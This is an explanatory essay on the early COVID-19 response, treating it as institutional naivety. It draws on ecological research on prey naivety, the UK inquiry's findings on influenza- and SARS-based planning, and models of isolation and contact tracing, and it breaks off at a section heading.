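# The early COVID-19 response as institutional naivety toward a novel threat

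## What does institutional naivety mean, and what happened in early 2020?

COVID-19 is the respiratory disease that the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes. Hospitals in Wuhan, in central China, noticed clusters of cases in late December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 the virus had reached nearly every country. Governments, national health agencies and the United Nations' World Health Organization (WHO) had to respond before anyone knew much about it. Most started from plans they had made for influenza or after the 2002–2003 epidemic of SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. Many were slow to accept that the new virus spread through the air and from people without symptoms.

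Institutional naivety is one proposed explanation for the slowness. An institution is naive in this sense when it fails to recognise a new threat, or uses a response made for a different one, because its past experience does not cover the new case. That response is usually a playbook, which is a standing plan based on assumptions about a known kind of threat. The word "naivety" comes from ecology, where its meaning is narrower than in everyday speech.

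### Naivety in prey animals

Ecologists call prey naive when it fails to recognise or defend itself against a predator its species has no experience with. The kakapo, a flightless parrot of New Zealand, evolved without mammalian predators. It nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to locate, so it was extremely vulnerable once mammals invaded the islands. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) puts its population at only 126 birds. According to *Novel predators emit novel cues*, alien predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators have, and naivety is the usual explanation.

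Early work treated naivety as all or nothing. Banks and Dickman (2007), in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*, split it into three levels:

1. The prey does not recognise the predator, and does nothing.
2. The prey recognises the predator but responds in a way that does not fit how it hunts, for instance by freezing in front of an animal that follows scent.
3. The prey responds in the right way but too weakly. It runs, and the predator outruns it.

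Carthey and Banks (2014), in *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions*, added a fourth level of naivety, over-response, in which the animal hides longer than it needs to and loses feeding time.

A correct sense of danger can still lead to the wrong response. Prey may pick up a general sign of a predator, such as forward-facing eyes or the smell of digested meat, and then use a defence that evolved against some other species. That defence can still work if the new predator belongs to a familiar "archetype", Carthey and Blumstein's term for the set of predators against which a given set of defences is effective. Novelty does harm only when the new predator differs in the one respect on which the old defence depends.

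Experience seems to reduce naivety, though there is less field evidence than theory. In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) surveyed households beside national parks in Sydney about bandicoots, small marsupials that dig conical holes in lawns at night. Across 197 usable yards, those with dogs had fewer holes than those without pets, while yards with cats did not differ. Dingoes, close relatives of domestic dogs, have lived on the Australian mainland for about 4,000 years, and cats for 200 at most. In *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016) ran a similar survey in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Among 548 respondents, they found no sign that bandicoots avoided either pet.

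The two surveys measured different things, so the result is weaker confirmation than it seems. In Sydney, the effect appeared in the holes but not in sightings of the animals. The Tasmanian survey asked about sightings and droppings, but not about holes.

There is also some doubt about which level of naivety does the most damage. Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators*, analysed 94 responses to predator cues and found that Australian mammals consistently recognise foxes as a threat. They recognise cats too, yet in four of the seven cat studies the animals took risks instead of defending themselves. The team concluded that simple failure to recognise alien predators does not explain the continuing losses of native mammals, and that researchers should look more closely at whether the animals respond in the right way.

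### What carries over to institutions

In their Sydney paper, Carthey and Banks applied naivety beyond predators to competitors, to plants and the animals that eat them, and to hosts and parasites. Applying it to institutions is a bigger stretch, since they are not organisms. But the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states asked for in 2020 to review the pandemic, came close to the same idea without using the word. In *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the panel wrote that people interpret new information through past experience. When faced with something truly new, they may stall in indecision or "impose our old models on the new events". The panel saw many examples of both responses.

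The three levels of naivety apply fairly directly to health agencies. An agency fails to recognise a threat when it records the first cases as a known disease or has no means of noticing them. It responds wrongly when it follows a plan whose assumptions are false for the new disease. It responds too weakly when it chooses a suitable measure but applies it late or on too small a scale.

A wrong response can begin innocently, as WHO's first report on the Wuhan cases shows. In that report, published on 5 January 2020 in its public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, WHO advised countries that its existing recommendations on "surveillance of influenza and severe acute respiratory infections still apply". This was a sensible default because nobody had yet announced the cause. Such a default becomes naive only if the institution keeps it after evidence shows that the new disease behaves differently.

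Weak responses are harder to interpret, because an institution can fail in the way a naive animal does without being naive. In autumn 2020 the Welsh government imposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, judged in its *Module 2 Report* that the lockdown came too late to reduce transmission significantly. By then every government in the UK had months of experience with the virus.

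Institutions also differ from prey in that they can learn from written warnings, while prey learns about a predator by meeting it or, over generations, by natural selection. Governments in 2020 may have lacked experience of such a virus, but they had been warned. By the Independent Panel's count, eleven high-level panels and commissions had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2011, and few of their recommendations had taken effect.

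An institution also consists of many people, some of whom may understand the threat long before the institution acts. Doctors and laboratory staff in Wuhan quickly began investigating the unusual pneumonias. When such people exist, the failure lies somewhere between them and the decision-makers. Unlike a bandicoot, an institution may also have motives to conceal a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) describes attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who had publicly shared information about the epidemic. Concealment can delay a response just as ignorance can, but it calls for a different remedy.

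Frank and colleagues considered whether Tasmanian bandicoots might recognise dogs but visit their yards anyway because they were hungry. They thought this unlikely because they saw no reason why hunger should matter in Hobart but not in Sydney. It is also hard for an outside observer of a government to distinguish officials who see a danger but decide that the drawbacks of acting are too great from officials who do not see it. We need to tell these cases apart to judge whether governments were naive in 2020.

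### Terms from epidemiology

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no control measures are in force. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the tenth round of infection contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, people. The average changes as people become immune or change their behaviour, and epidemiologists then call it R. Cases increase while R is above 1 and decline when it is below 1.

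R0 leaves out timing, and two diseases with the same R0 can differ greatly in how hard they are to stop. The incubation period is the time from infection to the first symptoms, and the latent period is the time from infection to becoming infectious. If the latent period is longer, people fall ill before they can infect others, but if it is shorter, they can infect others while still feeling well. For example, with an incubation period of five days and a latent period of three (invented figures), people would be infectious for two days before they had symptoms.

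Presymptomatic people are infected but not yet ill, while asymptomatic people are infected and never fall ill. Only follow-up after a test can distinguish them. Silent spread is transmission by people in either group while they have no symptoms. The reviews that the Independent Panel cites estimate that, on average, 17% to 20% of infections are asymptomatic. The asymptomatic share of transmission may be different, because people without symptoms may infect more or fewer others than people with symptoms do.

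Respiratory viruses leave the body in particles of many sizes. Droplets are large particles that fall or land nearby, while aerosols are small enough to float and be inhaled. Airborne transmission is infection by inhaling aerosols, either at close range or across a room. Keeping a distance protects well against droplets, but protection against aerosols also requires ventilation and closely fitting masks, so the long dispute over whether this virus was airborne had practical consequences.

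A case definition is the official criteria for who counts as a suspected case and who may be tested. In early 2020, these criteria focused on travel history. Someone who had caught the virus from a neighbour did not meet them, might not be tested, and would then be missing from the official count.

Containment means stopping every chain of infection early, mainly by isolating cases and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. Mitigation means slowing an epidemic that the authorities accept they cannot stop, so that fewer people are ill at once and hospitals can cope. Some governments later pursued elimination, which means reducing local transmission to zero and keeping it there.

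### Chronology, December 2019 to August 2020

Most of the dates below come from WHO's (2020) record of its own response. Accounts differ slightly on who detected the first cases. *Timeline of China releasing information on COVID-19 and advancing international cooperation* (2020), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, credits Wuhan's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, while the Congressional Research Service credits hospitals. The second entry for 30 January and the entries for 3 February and 9 March come from Science News' *This COVID-19 pandemic timeline shows how fast the coronavirus took over*.

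WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern is easy to confuse with its adoption of the word "pandemic" on 11 March. The declaration is a formal warning that WHO's Director-General can issue under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among member states. At the time, the regulations offered no intermediate level of warning. The word "pandemic" described the outbreak and was not a second legal warning.

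| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Wuhan hospitals identify cases of pneumonia of unknown origin | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to the city's hospitals | Independent Panel |
| 31 December | WHO's China office picks up a public statement by the commission | WHO |
| 9 January 2020 | WHO reports that Chinese authorities have identified a novel coronavirus as the cause | WHO |
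| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China | WHO |
| 14 January | WHO calls limited human-to-human transmission possible; it also tweets that Chinese investigators have found "no clear evidence" of it | WHO |
| 19 January | WHO's Western Pacific office tweets that there is evidence of limited human-to-human transmission | WHO |
| 20 January | China confirms human-to-human transmission on national television | Independent Panel |
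| 21 January | The United States reports its first case | WHO |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown; WHO's Emergency Committee divides equally on whether the outbreak is an international emergency | Independent Panel; WHO |
| 24 January | France reports the first cases in Europe | WHO |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | WHO |
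| 30 January | Scientists report that an infected person spread the virus before showing symptoms | Science News |
| 3 February | Japan quarantines the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*; 712 of the 3,711 people aboard eventually test positive | Science News |
| February–March | New epicentres emerge, including Lombardy in Italy and New York City | Independent Panel |
| 7 March | WHO marks 100,000 confirmed cases worldwide | WHO |
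| 9 March | Italy begins a national lockdown | Science News |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries | Independent Panel |
| 16 March | The UK government announces restrictions short of a stay-at-home order | Hallett |
| 23 March | The UK imposes its first national lockdown | Hallett |
| 2 April | WHO reports evidence of presymptomatic transmission | WHO |
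| 4 April | WHO reports more than one million confirmed cases | WHO |
| 5 June | WHO updates its advice on who should wear masks, and when | WHO |
| 9 July | WHO lists airborne transmission among the possible modes of spread | WHO |
| 7 August | WHO publishes revised definitions of suspected and probable cases | WHO |

Between 7 March and 4 April, confirmed cases grew tenfold, doubling roughly every eight days. These counts include only laboratory-confirmed infections. According to the Independent Panel, later analysis found significantly more cases and wider spread, inside and outside China, than had been recorded at the time.

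## What kind of epidemic had institutions prepared for?

Before 2020, UK planners planned for two kinds of epidemic. One was an influenza pandemic, which they expected to spread through the population whatever the government did. The other was a small outbreak of a disease like SARS, which would kill many of the people it infected but which hospitals and contact tracers could stop. They had no plan for a different disease that could spread as widely as influenza.

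The UK's planning is unusually well documented because its public inquiry could compel officials to hand over papers and testify. The inquiry gathered more than 18,000 relevant documents and called 68 witnesses for Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), which covers preparedness. Hallett concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### The influenza playbook

The UK had a single pandemic strategy, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. The department, which became the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) in 2018, wrote it after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too, and nobody updated it before COVID-19.

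The department based its assumptions on the influenza of the twentieth century. In its "reasonable worst case", up to 50% of the population would have symptoms, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. The UK had about 67 million people in 2020, so the worst case came to

67,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Between 1% and 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care. The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks.

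UK planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK, and they did not rely on local restrictions to buy time. *Pandemic Influenza*, a draft briefing by the Cabinet Office and Department of Health that the inquiry released in 2023, described a pandemic as "a rising tide of illness, not a single event".

Under the strategy, the government would advise people on hygiene and reducing close contact, but encourage those who were well to carry on as normal. Compliance would be voluntary, with legal compulsion as a last resort. Planners also intended to use antiviral medicines and vaccination to limit the harm. The Department of Health commissioned evidence reviews on antivirals, masks, mass gatherings and school closures to support the strategy. But Hallett found that the department had not worked out how to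 prevent the spread of a disease for which there was no drug or vaccine.

At most, this was a plan for mitigation, under which a similar number of people would eventually catch the disease. The alternative is suppression, in which a government reduces contact enough that R falls below 1 and most people escape infection, at least for a time. The 2011 strategy did not mention suppression, and it described the effectiveness of mitigation as "not certain".

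Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, which gave him some reason to blame it. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, who had been responsible for it even longer, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to plan for one that couldn't be stopped.

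If Hancock is right, a separate plan for coronaviruses would not have been enough. The UK would also have been poorly prepared for a severe influenza pandemic, because it had not planned to stop one.

### The SARS playbook

SARS infected 8,096 people worldwide in 2002–2003 and killed 774, or 9.6%. The UK investigated 368 suspected cases but had no onward transmission and no deaths. In 2005 its Health Protection Agency reviewed the experience of countries with large outbreaks and concluded that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home could control this type of disease, even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

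Containment of this kind works because severe illness brings patients to hospital, which makes cases easy to find. Border staff can also check travellers for fever. During a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, South Korea used temperature screening and quarantined about 17,000 people. All of this is much easier when nearly all infected people have symptoms, as they did with SARS.

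The UK built a small system of this kind after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016. Its High Consequence Infectious Diseases Programme covered diseases that are often fatal and hard to treat or to recognise quickly. The programme commissioned four centres in England for airborne diseases, each routinely providing two beds. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England (PHE), the national public-health agency, said it planned for numbers in the few hundreds. Mass testing and mass contact tracing were never part of PHE's plan.

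The UK may never have had a national SARS plan. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had one, but the government did not produce it when the inquiry asked, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. She received only two interim plans from health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014. PHE had described the MERS plan as an internal document. The UK's preparation for SARS therefore consisted mostly of expectations, supported by a few specialist beds and a small tracing service.

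### The gap between the two scenarios

The government's national risk assessments turned these expectations into numbers. For each type of risk, officials wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of the event. They wrote only two for human infectious diseases. In the table below, "casualties" are people who suffer harm short of death.

| Risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
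|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; casualties 50% of the population | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million casualties | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

In 2019 the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the emerging-disease scenario, partly because officials made different assumptions about the response. They calculated influenza deaths without allowing for any countermeasures, but assumed that basic contact tracing would control the emerging-disease outbreak. Planners therefore could not tell from the emerging-disease figure of 200 deaths what would happen if tracing failed.

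Officials had based the emerging-disease scenario on data from SARS. They drew on 2013 advice from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the health department. The committee thought an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Hallett judged that the department made a "significant error" in using SARS as the sole basis for the scenario despite this caution. This choice signalled to planners that a disease other than influenza would not be transmissible enough to cause a pandemic.

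For example, suppose an official in 2018 had asked whether the UK needed to be able to test hundreds of thousands of people. A planner expecting influenza would have said no, because tracing a disease that half the population would catch anyway would achieve little, and one expecting SARS would have said no because there would be only a few thousand cases. Mass testing makes sense only if a disease can reach pandemic scale and testing can still help to control it.

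Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat that produced the risk assessments, defended the approach, saying that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The intention was to build capabilities for a few representative risks and adapt them quickly. Several witnesses and departments went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

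Hallett accepted that nobody could expect the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. But she rejected the claim that the epidemic was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. WHO had listed both diseases as urgent research priorities in 2017. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic.

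Planners could have seen this gap before the pandemic without predicting a coronavirus. They had one scenario for a large influenza outbreak and another for a small outbreak of a different disease, but none for a large outbreak of anything other than influenza.

Other countries shared the UK's focus on influenza. Experts throughout the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale health threat. George Osborne, who ran the UK Treasury from 2010 to 2016, said he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a whole population to stay at home for months.

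### What the exercises tested

The UK's governments also rehearsed for epidemics, and participants in the early exercises noticed some of the gaps in preparation. Observations after Exercise Shipshape, a SARS exercise in June 2003, covered contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. The findings from Exercise Goliath, held in Northern Ireland that December, included a need for more discussion of how to prevent a virus's initial spread, as opposed to dealing with its impact.

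Two exercises in 2016 closely matched the two playbooks. In February, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's response and whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory. They agreed 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

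Exercise Cygnus, in October, lasted three days and involved more than 950 people. It simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Because the exercise started in week seven, participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Even so, the official finding was that the UK's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". This supports Hancock's view that the UK's problem went beyond planning for the wrong disease, since it was also unready for a severe influenza pandemic.

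Cygnus did lead to one useful change. During the exercise, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials then developed new protocols for making such decisions.

Cygnus also prompted ministers to consider stopping transmission. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should look at keeping non-essential workers at home and at "more radical measures". The next month officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up the exercise, but they left both ideas out of its work plan. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when preparations for a no-deal Brexit took priority. By June 2020, the government had still not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

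No exercise in any of the four UK nations tested an emerging disease at epidemic or pandemic scale, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or PHE had considered Exercises Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the UK might slow or halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

### Was it groupthink?

Hallett attributed the failure partly to groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. She identified three mistakes that officials shared. They believed the UK was well prepared, a view that international rankings encouraged. They believed preparing for influenza was enough for any pandemic, and they gave little advance thought to whether measures such as distancing would work.

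Many witnesses, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, also blamed groupthink. Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), and Claas Kirchhelle, the inquiry's expert on the structure of public health, rejected that explanation. Kirchhelle pointed out that the structural weaknesses were well known by 2020 and that officials had not acted on the warnings.

Some of the testimony suggests a simpler cause, that nobody had asked the experts to look beyond influenza. Peter Horby, who chaired the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department commissioned much of what the group discussed. Wendy Barclay, a virologist in the group, said that ministers and officials gave it so many tasks that it had no time to consider viruses other than influenza. She had assumed, without knowing, that other committees were discussing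 them. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the national vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it about pandemics other than influenza.

Experts in this position could be willing to disagree with one another and still miss the problem. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired the respiratory virus group before Horby, defended the arrangement and said an advisory committee should keep to its brief. Whitty preferred that committees spend about a fifth of their time on matters the government had not raised, and Hallett agreed. She also recommended regular use of "red teams", groups of outsiders who challenge official assumptions.

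### How the new virus compared with the plans

Apart from the growth in confirmed COVID-19 cases, which comes from WHO's counts, the facts in this table come from Hallett.

| | Pandemic influenza | SARS | SARS-CoV-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and extent | Planners assumed 15-week waves; past pandemic strains eventually infected over 90% of people | 8,096 cases worldwide, then stopped | Confirmed cases grew tenfold in four weeks in March 2020; over 90% of people eventually infected |
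| Severity | From 0.01–0.02% of cases fatal (2009) to 2.5–10% (1918) | 9.6% of cases fatal | 0.67–1.18% of infections fatal |
| Widespread infection without symptoms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measures | UK plan: hygiene and distancing advice, antivirals, vaccination | Tracing, quarantine, isolation | Early border restrictions, testing, tracing and quarantine in South Korea and Taiwan; later, vaccines |

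The severity figures are only roughly comparable because those for influenza and SARS are shares of cases, while the SARS-CoV-2 figure is a share of all infections, including undiagnosed ones. The row on symptoms is only a rough guide to when people are infectious.

The influenza planners correctly expected a virus that would reach most of the population, and their worst-case death toll was of the right order of magnitude. If 90% of the UK's 67 million people had caught SARS-CoV-2 before there was a vaccine, the fatality figures in the table would imply roughly 400,000 to 710,000 deaths. The official count was 225,668, after lockdowns and vaccination. But the planners wrongly treated spread on that scale as inevitable. The SARS playbook included several of the measures that South Korea and Taiwan used successfully in early 2020, but the UK had prepared to use them for only a few hundred people.

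The 2011 strategy also had merits that do not depend on the disease. It aimed to limit harm to society and the economy as well as to health, and it recognised that nobody could assess a new virus until data came in. It said that plans should be flexible and could be adapted to a disease such as SARS. Officials summed up this belief as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but they had not built the testing, tracing and quarantine systems needed to adapt the plans. The government virtually abandoned the strategy in 2020, perhaps too readily.

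### What the UK has changed since

Officials began by broadening the national risk assessment, which in 2022 included more generic pandemic and emerging-disease scenarios. Two years later, Hallett still considered the improvements a work in progress. In June 2026, UKHSA published its first five-year assessment of health security risks. It ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential highest and gave influenza and a novel coronavirus as examples, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* (2026).

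The 2011 strategy remained in place until 25 March 2026, when Sharon Hodgson, a health minister, announced its replacement. The replacement, DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, covers several routes of transmission, including transmission by insects, and starts from the premise that no two pandemics are identical. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* includes a commitment to larger stockpiles of chemicals and equipment for testing.

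The new document has a different purpose from the old one. DHSC describes it as a programme for improving capabilities between now and 2030, and says it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. This fits senior officials' evidence to the inquiry that they had relied too much on plans and now wanted flexible capabilities. But the document does not settle who would do what in the first weeks of an outbreak. The Faculty of Public Health (FPH), a professional body, called the strategy an important step forward in April 2026 but wanted clearer governance and a sustained workforce.

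The worst case has hardly changed since 2011. DHSC cites a 2025 projection for a respiratory pandemic with no countermeasures, in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital care and 840,000 die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die, the same upper limits that the Department of Health set for influenza then. The scenario now covers respiratory diseases in general.

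The government also held a much larger exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Every government department, the devolved governments and local responders dealt with a simulated pathogen over several weeks. The full report, due in winter 2026, should show whether participants practised stopping the disease or, as in Cygnus, only coping with it.

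## Why did isolating the sick fail to stop this virus?

Isolating sick people prevents only the infections they would have caused afterwards. SARS patients became most infectious several days into their illness, so hospitals had time to isolate them before then. People with SARS-CoV-2 could infect others before they felt ill, and some may have done so without ever falling ill. Even those with clear symptoms often spent days in the community before anyone isolated them.

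Epidemiologists had known since the SARS epidemic that isolating the sick could fail if people were infectious before they had symptoms. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked why simple measures had worked against SARS and whether they would work against other diseases. They concluded that the timing of transmission mattered as much as R0.

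### The infections that isolation misses

The model follows an average infected person from the moment of infection. One curve shows how infectious the person is over time, and the area under it is R0. Another shows the probability that the person still has no symptoms. Together, the curves give theta (θ), the share of R0 that comes from transmission by people without symptoms, including those who never fall ill.

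If every sick person went into isolation the moment symptoms began, the virus could spread only from people without symptoms. Each case would then cause R0 × θ new infections, where θ is the share of transmission that occurs without symptoms. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, so control requires θ < 1/R0. Isolation can work when R0 is 2 if θ is less than a half, but when R0 is 10, θ must be less than a tenth.

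Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four diseases:

| Disease | R0 | θ | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation of the sick is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolating 90% of the sick may not be enough, but adding effective tracing is |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control, even with tracing and 90% quarantine |
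| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | Isolation and tracing achieve little early on |

Some of these figures are based on little evidence. The upper limit for influenza's R0 came from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and the estimate of θ drew on an unpublished Soviet experiment. The SARS figure is more reliable, because the team chose assumptions that would make θ as large as possible and still got less than 11%.

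On these estimates, UK planners had good reason to think that isolation could contain SARS and that influenza would be hard to contain this way. But a new disease could have any combination of R0 and θ, so Fraser and colleagues recommended measuring θ early in any outbreak of a new disease. Contact tracing among the first few hundred cases would make this possible.

### The calculation for COVID-19

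No health service isolates every sick person at once. Let e be the share of symptomatic cases that it isolates at the onset of symptoms. Isolation does nothing about the silent share of transmission, θ. The remaining share, 1 − θ, continues only among the cases that the service misses, which are a fraction 1 − e of the total. So

R = R0 × [θ + (1 − e)(1 − θ)] = R0 × [1 − e(1 − θ)].

For R to fall below 1, the service must isolate a share

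e > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − θ).

With an R0 of 2.5, the top of the fraction is 0.6. If θ is 0.10, close to the upper limit for SARS, the service must isolate 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, of symptomatic cases, which is demanding but possible.

He, Lau and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* that 44% of secondary cases caught the virus from someone who did not yet have symptoms (95% confidence interval 30% to 57%). If θ is 0.44, the required share is 0.6/0.56, or 107%, which is impossible. Even with perfect isolation, R would be 2.5 × 0.44 = 1.1, and the epidemic would keep growing.

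The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval.

| θ | Share of symptomatic cases to isolate | R with perfect isolation | R with 75% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 86% | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 0.44 | Impossible | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 0.57 | Impossible | 1.43 | 1.69 |

At the lower end, isolation alone could still work in theory. In practice, a health service would have to isolate 86% of symptomatic people as soon as they developed a cough or fever, in the middle of the winter influenza season. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) points out that early symptoms of COVID-19 tend not to be specific to the disease.

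Isolation was still worth doing. Lowering R from 2.5 to 1.1 reduces the tenth round of infection from a single case from about 9,500 people to about 2.6. Bringing R below 1 would then take a further cut in transmission of about 9%, or about 31% if the service isolated only 75% of symptomatic cases. That cut had to come from measures that also reached people who felt well.

### Why the two coronaviruses differed

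A disease's incubation period, which ends when symptoms begin, and its latent period, which ends when infectiousness begins, can end at different times. In SARS patients, the amount of virus was very low just after symptoms began and peaked 5 to 10 days into the illness. Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, attribute presymptomatic spread of COVID-19 to the opposite mismatch, in which infectiousness begins before symptoms.

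Researchers can rarely observe the moment of infection, so they often infer it from the serial interval, which is the time between when one person develops symptoms and when the person they infect does. If people passed on a virus when their own symptoms began, the average serial interval would equal the average incubation period. A longer serial interval means transmission usually happens after symptoms begin.

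The mean serial interval for SARS in Singapore was 8.4 days, and Fraser and colleagues estimated a mean incubation period of 4.25 days. SARS patients therefore infected others about four days after falling ill, on average. In *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) analysed 449 early cases outside Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, and found a mean serial interval of 5.7 days and a median incubation period of 4.6 days. Comparing a mean with a median is imprecise, but the figures suggest that much transmission happened close to symptom onset. The serial intervals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.5 days, so some infections probably came well before onset and others well after.

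Border checks for symptoms had the same weakness as isolation. According to the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, two modelling studies found that screening travellers at departure and arrival would detect only about 34% to 54% of cases.

An estimated θ of 44% placed SARS-CoV-2 in the range for influenza. But COVID-19 was slower than influenza, which has an incubation period of about two days. Fraser and colleagues thought influenza's speed would probably make tracing and quarantine unfeasible. Tracers had a little more time with COVID-19. Too much transmission came from people without symptoms for the SARS playbook to work, but tracing was more realistic than the influenza playbook assumed.

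### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracing can stop some silent transmission because tracers don't wait for people to fall ill before quarantining them. They ask a sick person to name recent contacts, then quarantine those contacts, ideally before any of them becomes infectious.

A small extension of the formula shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that everyone who catches the virus eventually has symptoms, and that tracing starts only from isolated cases. Let c be the share of these cases' infected contacts whom tracers quarantine before they infect anyone else. Then

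R = R0 × [eθ(1 − c) + (1 − e)].

With R0 at 2.5, θ at 0.44 and 75% of cases isolated, R is 1.45 without tracing. It falls below 1 if tracers reach about 55% of infected contacts in time. If the service finds and isolates only half of all cases, tracing cannot bring R below 1, because the missed cases alone contribute 1.25 to R and tracers have no way to identify their contacts.

Fraser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed simulation. When isolation was more than 90% effective, perfect tracing could reduce transmission by up to another factor of four. Tracing helped less when isolation was poor, and at very high values of θ neither measure had much effect.

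Speed matters because a contact who is already infectious when a tracer calls has probably infected someone. A patient might infect a friend one day before falling ill. If the friend's incubation period is 4.6 days and infectiousness starts two days before symptoms (an assumed figure), the friend becomes infectious 2.6 days after infection, which is only 1.6 days after the patient's symptoms began. In that time the patient has to seek a test, receive the result and speak to a tracer, who has to find the friend. If the test takes three days, the friend will be infectious before the result arrives.

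*Early Insights* describes an early model of COVID-19 in which tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with an R0 above 2.5 only when less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. Longer delays between symptoms and isolation made control even harder.

*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to improve on ordinary contact tracing. Mobile phone apps can alert contacts quickly, though they had mixed success during the pandemic. In backward tracing, tracers look for the source of a patient's infection. This can be efficient when a few people or places cause many of the infections, since the source may have infected others too.

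Testing people without symptoms can find silent spreaders. But tests were scarce in early 2020, and Demers and colleagues found that presymptomatic transmission does not always justify using more of a limited supply on people who feel well. The best allocation also depends on R0 and the length of the latent period. Mass testing was therefore not an obvious remedy, at least until laboratories could do enough of it.

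### How much transmission was silent?

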